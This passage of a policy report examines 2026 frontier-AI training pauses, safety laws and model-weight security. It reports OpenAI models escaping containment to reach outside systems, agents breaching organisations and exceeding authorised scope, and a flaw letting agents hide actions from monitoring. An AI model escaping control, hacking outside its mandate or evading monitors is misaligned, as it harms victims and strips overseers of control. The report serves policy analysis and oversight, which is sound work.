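There is less public evidence that developers cut testing short. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Shorter reviews could still be adequate if automated tests do more of the work, so length alone is weak evidence that testing got worse. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No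 court has yet tested that allegation.

### The commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of companies' promises with their conduct. Wang and colleagues turned eight commitments, first drawn up in 2023, into a detailed scoring scheme and graded the 16 companies that had signed them on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

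The companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. This is surprising because companies have strong commercial reasons to guard weights against theft. The most likely explanation is that the study measured disclosure. A company with excellent security could score zero if it published nothing about it, and some secrecy is reasonable because details can help an intruder. But a customer or regulator reading the public documents couldn't distinguish that company from one that left its weights unprotected.

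Developers have published more since then. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated safety frameworks during 2025, though most risk management remains voluntary. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, some of which outside experts must review. More documents would probably raise some of the 2025 scores, but would not show that security had improved.

### The stoppages of 2026

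OpenAI first paused work after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, when it immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then reviewed the jobs one by one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, disclosed two further measures. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking had contributed to both decisions.

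The pause was only partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and the largest run stayed on hold only until 28 August. The new monitoring may be a bigger burden than the pause. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and this extra computing will be needed for as long as the monitoring continues.

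The second pause began after a model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company now trains these models without internet access and intends to keep doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

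After the second incident, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI had reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. AI agents that OpenAI later set to attack these services found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had made improvements in two weeks, but it restarted training before finding the remaining routes out.

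OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported this, as Reuters noted in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Other developers also paused or delayed work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had revealed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company describes as independent of any security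 incident. Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research jobs with code execution or internet tools | Hugging Face break-in | Varied by job | Jobs that met stricter isolation rules; many Astra jobs were still waiting on 18 August |
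| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The break-in and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Training, with wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August | The run itself |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | Training and internal use; training without internet access |
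| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | Open-ended when reported | Nothing when reported |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Followed breaches during tests | Several weeks for the environments | Details unclear |
| Anthropic: initial training of new frontier models | No incident, by its own account | Six weeks | Details unclear |
| Meta: a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Details unclear |

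### Why they stopped when they did

Most of the restraint came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's two training pauses followed escapes by its own models, and Anthropic's halt followed breaches by its own models. But Anthropic dropped its promise, and OpenAI wrote its clause about rivals, before either faced the situation it feared. An incident gives a company more reason to pause. OpenAI has had to warn more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another break-in would anger more victims and possibly bring more lawsuits. Stopping for 11 days may therefore have been in OpenAI's own interest, even if the company ignored most of the harm to others.

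OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay fit this explanation less well. OpenAI stopped the Astra release because of an internal test, with no reported victim. However, it did so within months of the Hugging Face attack, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a developer will wait without being prompted by an accident, but the only support for that account is Anthropic's own statement.

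No binding rule held rivals back in any of these cases, so developers do sometimes accept delays unilaterally, which the race models, read strictly, would not predict. But the pauses were short. At the rates in Gan's baseline, an 11-day pause would reduce a developer's expected reward by only about 1%. Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed some of their work during the same summer, so each probably lost less ground than if the other had continued at full speed. No leading developer is on record as having stopped for six months while its rivals went ahead.

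Outsiders could verify very little of this as it happened. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For those three weeks, a rival willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did could not have known that OpenAI had resumed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not checked the repairs.

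Outside scrutiny may improve. ITPro reported that OpenAI signed agreements in November giving METR and three other evaluators access to internal models, code and monitoring systems. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so it might notice a shortcut in safety work that no public document would reveal.

Until outsiders have that kind of access at every major developer, nobody can count how often developers choose safety over speed. Most known cases became public through an incident, a press report or a company's own announcement. Companies have more reason to announce a pause than a shortcut, such as dropping a week of testing, but a delay may also go unnoticed if the company has not yet named a release date. The known cases therefore show that developers have both delayed releases for safety and cut safety work to save time, but not which is more common.

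### What developers say about each other's pace

Several company leaders now describe the problem much as the economists do. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators but not to slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

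Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's delay of Muse. The delay shows that a company can hold back a product it considers unready, but not that it would keep doing so while a rival took its customers, which is the case that worries Amodei.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for common standards by citing the competitive disadvantage caused by the company's September pause, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models cross agreed capability limits. InfoCom reported that OpenAI had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*,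 published in October, OpenAI favoured combining collective action by developers with government intervention.

These statements are weak evidence that competition caused anyone to cut back on safety work, because a company that wants to excuse a dropped promise or see its rivals regulated has reason to blame competition. But independent experts also take the problem seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. On average, they gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of contributing to a catastrophe (which could mean over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if current practices continued. With practical countermeasures, only five risks stayed above 10%, and competition wasn't one of them. This suggests the experts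 thought it more manageable than some other risks, though the figures are averages of personal judgements.

A shared limit would need a measure that every company could trust. OpenAI proposes combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own progress on the measure, but it calculated the figures with internal code, so its rivals can't check them.

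## Writing the duty: who must do what, and when

Lawmakers can require developers to find and fix exploitable gaps before the industry agrees on how to measure capability. The European Union and several American states already have such laws. Lawmakers had to decide whom to cover, when the duty begins and what a developer must do, and each decision left some of these gaps outside the law.

### Whom to cover

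Most laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, apply above a certain amount of training computation. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. If Heron has 300 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens, its training takes about 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

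The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", so Heron's company would owe the Act's stricter duties if it sold Heron in Europe. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations and would not cover the company. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. If the company trained a successor with five times the computing power while earning $300 million a year, SB 53 would require it to report serious incidents and publish some facts about each release, but not to have a safety plan.

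A computing threshold is convenient because a developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross it. But the threshold measures danger only roughly. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and obtain much of its ability with far less computing, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. The European Commission can therefore change its threshold in either direction and add smaller models individually. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would let officials raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Raising it would exempt companies whose models had become ordinary, but would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing.

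Financial thresholds exempt small companies, but revenue is an odd measure of danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion without selling anything would be exempt from a large developer's duties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, an earlier version used only a revenue threshold of more than $500 million, which would have exempted more such companies.

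Replacing "and" with "or" would fix this. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* describes a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to cover any company that spends $100 million a year on computing power for frontier training or earns $500 million a year from AI. The spending threshold fits the risk better, because a model can be worth stealing long before anyone pays to use it.

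Lawmakers can also base a duty on how a system is used. Article 15 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, whatever the size of the model. This protects people from a small, badly secured hiring tool that would fall below a computing threshold. It does little about a general assistant that helps someone write malicious software, so the EU uses a computing threshold as well.

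### When the duty begins

A duty that starts at release is the easiest to enforce because everyone can see when a model is released. The American AI Security Act, a House bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine a model shortly before release. An examination at that stage is too late to prevent a theft of weights during training or a break-in during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

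The AI Act applies earlier in the lifecycle. Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and under the Commission's guidelines a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the main pre-training run. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", so the Act may not cover a model that a company never sells and uses only for its own work. Models like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after its internal tests, most need containment, but a company's decision not to sell such a model could remove its European duty to contain it.

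SB 53 handles this better. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a large enough training run. Its plan must cover the security of unreleased weights, and large developers must assess the risk from their own internal use. The FRONTIER Act copies much of this but would give a newly large developer 90 days to publish its plan. Such a developer could have valuable weights on its servers before the plan was due. Requiring the plan before the run starts would prevent this with little extra burden, because the developer already knows how large the run will be.

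Few lawmakers have imposed duties at the planning and data collection stages. With a duty that early, developers would catch poisoned documents before they entered a model and excessive permissions before engineers came to depend on them. But the duty would also apply to many projects that never produce anything dangerous. One compromise is to start the duty when a company commits money to a training run above the threshold, and at first require little more than records of data sources and planned permissions.

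### Making developers follow their own plans

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its model weights. The law doesn't prescribe the methods, but it requires the developer to follow the ones in its framework.

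New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes the same approach from 1 January 2027 and, according to Kodama and Chen, requires more detailed frameworks. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed the ban. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

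This form suits a field where methods change every few months and developers know their own systems best. A regulator can also compare conduct with a written promise more easily than it can decide what would have been safe. But precise promises create much more legal exposure than vague ones. A company that writes "we will retest every fix within ten days" can break the law by taking eleven, which would almost never happen if it had written "we retest fixes as appropriate."

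SB 53 also lets the company rewrite its promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A law that makes such plans binding will stop a developer from quietly ignoring them, but competition can still weaken the plans, as Anthropic's withdrawn promise and OpenAI's clause about rivals suggest.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups therefore urged the Senate to have the government, rather than the companies, set the standards. The FRONTIER Act would do this only in part. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but a new under secretary of commerce would have to issue minimum requirements for them within 180 days and review those requirements every year. The law's effect would depend on whether the requirements told developers to describe their testing or specified when and how they must test.

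### Setting a general standard

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must "assess and mitigate" that risk, test the model against attack and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". These duties apply regardless of what the developer has promised. They took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

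Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. It names several attacks to guard against where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed this and the other high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the start date of Article 55.

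Words like "adequate" in a law can cover attacks that nobody had thought of when it passed. They also leave engineers unsure what the law requires, and may let a careless one argue afterwards that everyone else did the same. The EU addresses this with a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter contains ten commitments. Under these, developers write a safety framework, identify and analyse risks, and decide whether those risks are acceptable. They apply safety and security measures and report the results to the Commission's AI Office before release. The remaining commitments cover responsibility within the company, serious incidents and records.

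Signing the Code is one way to show compliance. A developer that declines, as Meta did, must show that its own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. Signatories choose their own level of acceptable risk, so the European system partly resembles California's. In Europe, however, Article 55 still applies to signatories, and the Commission can challenge a risk limit that is too lenient.

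In September, US senators were discussing a general standard that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking "reasonable steps" to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. Another Senate bill would instead make developers liable for failing to implement "reasonable safeguards" if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Courts would then define "reasonable" case by case, and only after someone had been harmed.

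### Forbidding known vulnerabilities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell these products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", so far as their risk assessment shows this requirement is relevant. They must also test the products regularly and "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay" for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Of these laws, the Act sets the clearest duty to fix vulnerabilities. It also requires manufacturers to use their risk assessment from the planning stage onward.

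Whether the Act covers an AI model depends on how the company supplies it. If customers install a Heron app, the Act covers the app and the company servers it depends on. If customers use Heron only through a website, the Act mostly doesn't apply, because an online service alone is not a product. Weights sold for download are probably software under the Act, though it doesn't expressly address them. Weights given away outside any commercial activity are largely exempt, and the Act doesn't cover a model that never leaves the company, because that model is not on the market.

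The wording works for a flaw in the app's login page, which engineers can fix and then show is fixed, but it works poorly for refusals. If every trick that gets past refusals, like those Franco tested, counted as a "known exploitable vulnerability", probably no company could sell a current language model. The Act covers weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit, so most harmful answers probably fall outside it. Gaps that allow misuse therefore need a different rule, such as a maximum success rate for these tricks.

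The word "known" is also risky, because a company can avoid knowing about a problem by not looking for it. The Act's separate duty to test reduces the temptation to do this. Any lawmaker who uses the phrase in an AI law should include the testing duty too.

### Redrafting "reasonable steps"

Suppose a bill requires developers to "take reasonable steps to address vulnerabilities". An engineer at Heron's company couldn't tell from this who must act, when the time starts to run or what would count as finished. An inspector couldn't tell either. Here is one way to redraft it, with illustrative time limits:

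> The developer must name a senior employee, the gap owner, who answers for exploitable gaps in its models and in the systems that build, test or run them. The time limits start when a test, report or log gives any employee good reason to believe that a gap exists, at any stage from planning to withdrawal. Within two days, the gap owner must classify the gap as severe or ordinary, using the regulator's definitions, and must immediately block or suspend whatever a severe gap affects. The developer must close a severe gap within 14 days and an ordinary one within 60. If it cannot, the affected function must stay off. Before the gap owner declares a gap closed, someone who did not work on the fix must repeat the original attack and try new variants. The results must fall within a limit that the developer set in writing beforehand and the regulator has not rejected. The developer must retest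 in the same way after any further training and before wider use. It must record the evidence, the fix, every retest, the residual risk and the name of the person who accepted that risk, and keep the record until five years after the model is withdrawn.

Suppose a user gets harmful answers from Heron by putting requests inside a persuasive story. A support worker receives the complaint on 3 March, which starts the time limits even if no manager hears of it. By 5 March, the gap owner has classified the gap as severe and switched off the affected function for new and existing accounts. The company has until 17 March to train the model further and retest it. It can take longer if it needs to, but customers won't have the function in the meantime.

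If the written limit is a success rate of 1%, testers who make 300 fresh attempts without a success can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. At a true rate of 1%, all 300 attempts would fail only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). If one attempt succeeds, testers need about 470 attempts in all for the same confidence. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would try, so 300 copies of the same story would provide very little evidence.

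When the company later trains Heron to handle spreadsheets, paragraph 4 requires another retest, which should reveal that the old flaw has returned. The FRONTIER Act might not cover this retraining, because its definition of a "substantial modification" concerns significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. The harmless training that undid refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments involved no such change.

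A company could still evade the redrafted clause by calling severe gaps ordinary, so the regulator writes the definitions. Short deadlines could also encourage narrow patches, though the new variants in the retest should catch some of those. Poisoned training data may take months to remove, so paragraph 3 lets the developer keep the function off rather than claim a repair it has not made. The clause also doesn't require developers to search for gaps. It needs a companion duty to test for all three kinds at set points, because otherwise developers who search less will find fewer gaps and have less to fix.

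### SB 1047 and its veto

California nearly adopted a much stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

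Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom's first objection applied almost equally well. But it dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. These demands on developers were probably a bigger obstacle than the threshold. As of December 2026, no American law on frontier models requires as much before training as SB 1047 would have.

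### Proposals at the end of 2026

Newsom has since moved back towards what he rejected. On 18 November 2026, he published recommendations that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. Random Lengths News reports that developers would have to undergo independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. They would also need verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency or cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Testing at every stage would cover many of the gaps left by a check at release. But these are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January, so the next governor and legislature will decide whether to act on them.

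In Congress, the two main House bills have opposite weaknesses. The FRONTIER Act covers training and internal use but does little to directly require developers to fix problems. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge its safety measures. If that organisation recommended corrections, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it "has taken or intends to take" in response. The organisation would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. Future regulations could make some corrections compulsory, and the commerce secretary could suspend work that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a developer could respond to a serious finding with only a plan, and the bill itself sets no deadline for completing it.

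The outside organisation would also accept safety measures if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits worth $100 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $60 billion would pass, even if a $1 billion repair would reduce the expected loss to $10 billion. A better test would be whether each further repair prevents more harm than it costs.

The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November, would impose stronger duties, but they would start late. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check a model for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. The same rules would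 apply after a substantial modification. Combining the duty to act on these recommendations with the other bill's coverage of internal use would produce a stronger law than either bill alone.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte, its Republican sponsor. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes any new law uncertain.

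Australia announced its plan for frontier AI duties on 10 November, the same day as a review of how an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six proposed duties. Companies would have to keep security controls at all stages of development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety and security frameworks, and respond as standards change, which could keep the law current. But the government has published no draft law, start date or threshold, and the duty to "manage" serious risks could mean anything from writing a risk register to halting a training run.

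| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Earliest stage covered | Fix or describe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations; $500 million annual revenue for the main duties | Training | Describe, then follow the description |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Starts 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations; $500 million annual revenue for the main duties | Training | Describe in more detail, then follow it |
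| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | 10^25 operations (presumption); no revenue test | Training, if the model reaches the market | Fix: "assess and mitigate" |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk use; no computing or revenue test | Design | Fix to an "appropriate" level |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 2026; the rest from December 2027 | Connected products; no computing or revenue test | Planning, if the product reaches the market | Fix known exploitable vulnerabilities |
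| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | 10^26 operations; $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending over three years for large developers | Training | Mostly describe; fix under an emergency order or later regulations |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, in committee | "Covered" models | Just before release | Generally fix what the NSA recommends |
| California's recommendations | Not yet law | Open | Training | Meet state standards, still unwritten |
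| Australia's six duties | Announced; no draft law | Open | Development | "Manage" serious risks; details open |

### Objections

Opponents of new rules usually object first to their cost. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump's warning that strong regulation could drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Paperwork and testing seem unlikely to do that. The smallest "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act would have spent $1 billion in three years, so a compliance programme costing $10 million a year would add 3% to its spending. Delay is a more serious problem, but in Gan's model most of the harm disappears when rivals must wait too, so a review that all competitors must pass harms each developer much less than that developer would expect.

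Reviews can also delay security fixes. If a fix counted as a substantial modification, a developer under the American AI Security Act might have to leave a flawed model in service for up to 60 days while the NSA examined the fixed version. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting developers release urgent fixes before they are reviewed.

Companies also fear conflicting state rules. In FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Representative Erin Houchin warns that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would slow American companies down while China advanced. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft act, the predecessor of the FRONTIER Act, could have overridden all three state frontier laws.

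So far the patchwork of state laws is small. Kodama and Chen call the New York law "quite similar" to California's, and a developer can meet both by following the stricter rule wherever they differ, such as reporting incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The laws would conflict if several states required different technical tests, as California's recommendations might encourage. Yet the FRONTIER Act as introduced would mainly block state rules on disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. A state duty to fix gaps is not on its list and might survive. The rewritten bill would override only weaker state laws, which is roughly what Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for. This would protect stronger state laws but leave companies with more than one set of rules.

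The worry about premature standards has better evidence behind it, including Anthropic's trouble applying its own danger thresholds. But it is mainly a reason not to write particular tests into statute, since a test written into law in 2024 would probably be useless now. Lawmakers can require a named owner, a deadline and a retest without a mature science of AI risk. Regulators can set the numerical limits separately and revise them every year. Where no good test exists, they can require the developer to restrict access until one does.

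Finally, some people doubt that AI needs special duties. Reuters reports Trump's view that existing authorities give the government adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. This view has considerable merit for security gaps, since most of the defences are conventional. A lawmaker could reasonably require established security practice and add only a few rules for model weights. But misuse and containment gaps need their own tests, and prosecutors can't make a developer run them before the harm that would allow a prosecution.

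## Protecting model weights and development systems from intruders

Keeping intruders out of an AI company is mostly ordinary computer security, such as strong logins, prompt software updates and tight limits on who can access anything valuable. Theft of the model weights is especially serious because someone can copy them in minutes and the developer can't disable a stolen copy. The developer therefore has to list what it must protect, decide which attackers it intends to stop, choose a level of protection, apply controls, test them and record what remains exposed.

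### What intruders want and how they get in

For the company building Heron, the list of assets starts with the weights, including every saved copy. It also includes the training data, which an intruder could poison, the code that trains and runs the model, the passwords and access keys to everything else, and the chips and data centres used for training. ETSI requires developers to record these assets and how they connect. The connections matter because a forgotten test server with nothing else of value on it may hold a key to a server with valuable assets.

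Know-how also needs protection, and it is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights in one place, but RAND points out that the techniques behind them are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Securing the weights would not have stopped the hacker who reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, an incident described in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on securing unreleased models.

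Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in. They do this through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US agencies have accused AI companies based in China of doing this to American models. The defence is to monitor and limit what customer accounts can extract, which is a separate job from guarding the weights.

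A well-documented intrusion in April 2026 came through a supplier. A small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. Anthropic considered the model dangerously good at hacking and was limiting it to selected organisations. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

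Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the group had reached its core systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), adds that Anthropic has since revoked the access.

The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, and nobody appears to have copied the weights. Still, it used a restricted model for about two weeks, and all it needed was a contractor's access and a good guess. A company that assessed only its own network would have missed both.

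### Choosing a level of protection

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out the five security levels usually used to judge how well model weights are protected. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
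| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking group on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

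The report also lists 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which attackers could carry out each, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer with excellent encryption but careless hiring therefore can't claim SL4, because a state could place someone on its staff.

Heron's company should choose a security level based on what a thief could do with the model. If Heron has middling hacking ability and is no better at biology than models anyone can download, SL3 may be enough. But special hardware and secure buildings can take years to arrange, so the company has to choose a level for the model it expects to have by then. If it expects to have a dangerous successor to Heron in two years, it needs to start work on SL4 now.

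Leading developers appear to be around SL3. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters couldn't verify it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate for the industry. If these estimates are right, the companies can probably resist criminals but not a determined intelligence service, and they fall short of the SL4 that Anthropic now recommends for the industry.

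Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that Anthropic accepts it must invest more to resist advanced state attackers, while OpenAI says it has many layers of protection. Anthropic also describes its main controls on weights in its risk reports. That description is useful, but neither it nor the companies' other public statements can show that the controls would hold against ten professionals working for several months.

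The levels may also be becoming outdated. The resources in the table are from 2024, and a strong hacking model might now let ten people do what once took many more. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, found that models' hacking ability had led to more changes in Anthropic's report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security. A developer that reached SL3 two years ago shouldn't assume it still meets that level.

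### Controls in the European Code

Commitment 6 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) covers security throughout a model's lifecycle. Signatories first set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any others they expect. The Code lets them decide how high to set this goal. They then apply a list of controls, which they may phase in as the model becomes more capable. They may substitute another control that achieves the same objective if they justify the change.

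Some of the controls are standard at any careful company, such as multi-factor login, email filtering and software updates. To protect the weights specifically, Heron's company would keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and an alarm would sound if anyone copied the weights to a machine outside the company's control. It would encrypt stored copies and decrypt them only in temporary memory. Where appropriate, it would use confidential computing, in which the chip shields the weights from the rest of the machine and proves which software is running before it receives the key. Even someone with full control of the server's operating system should then be unable to read the weights.

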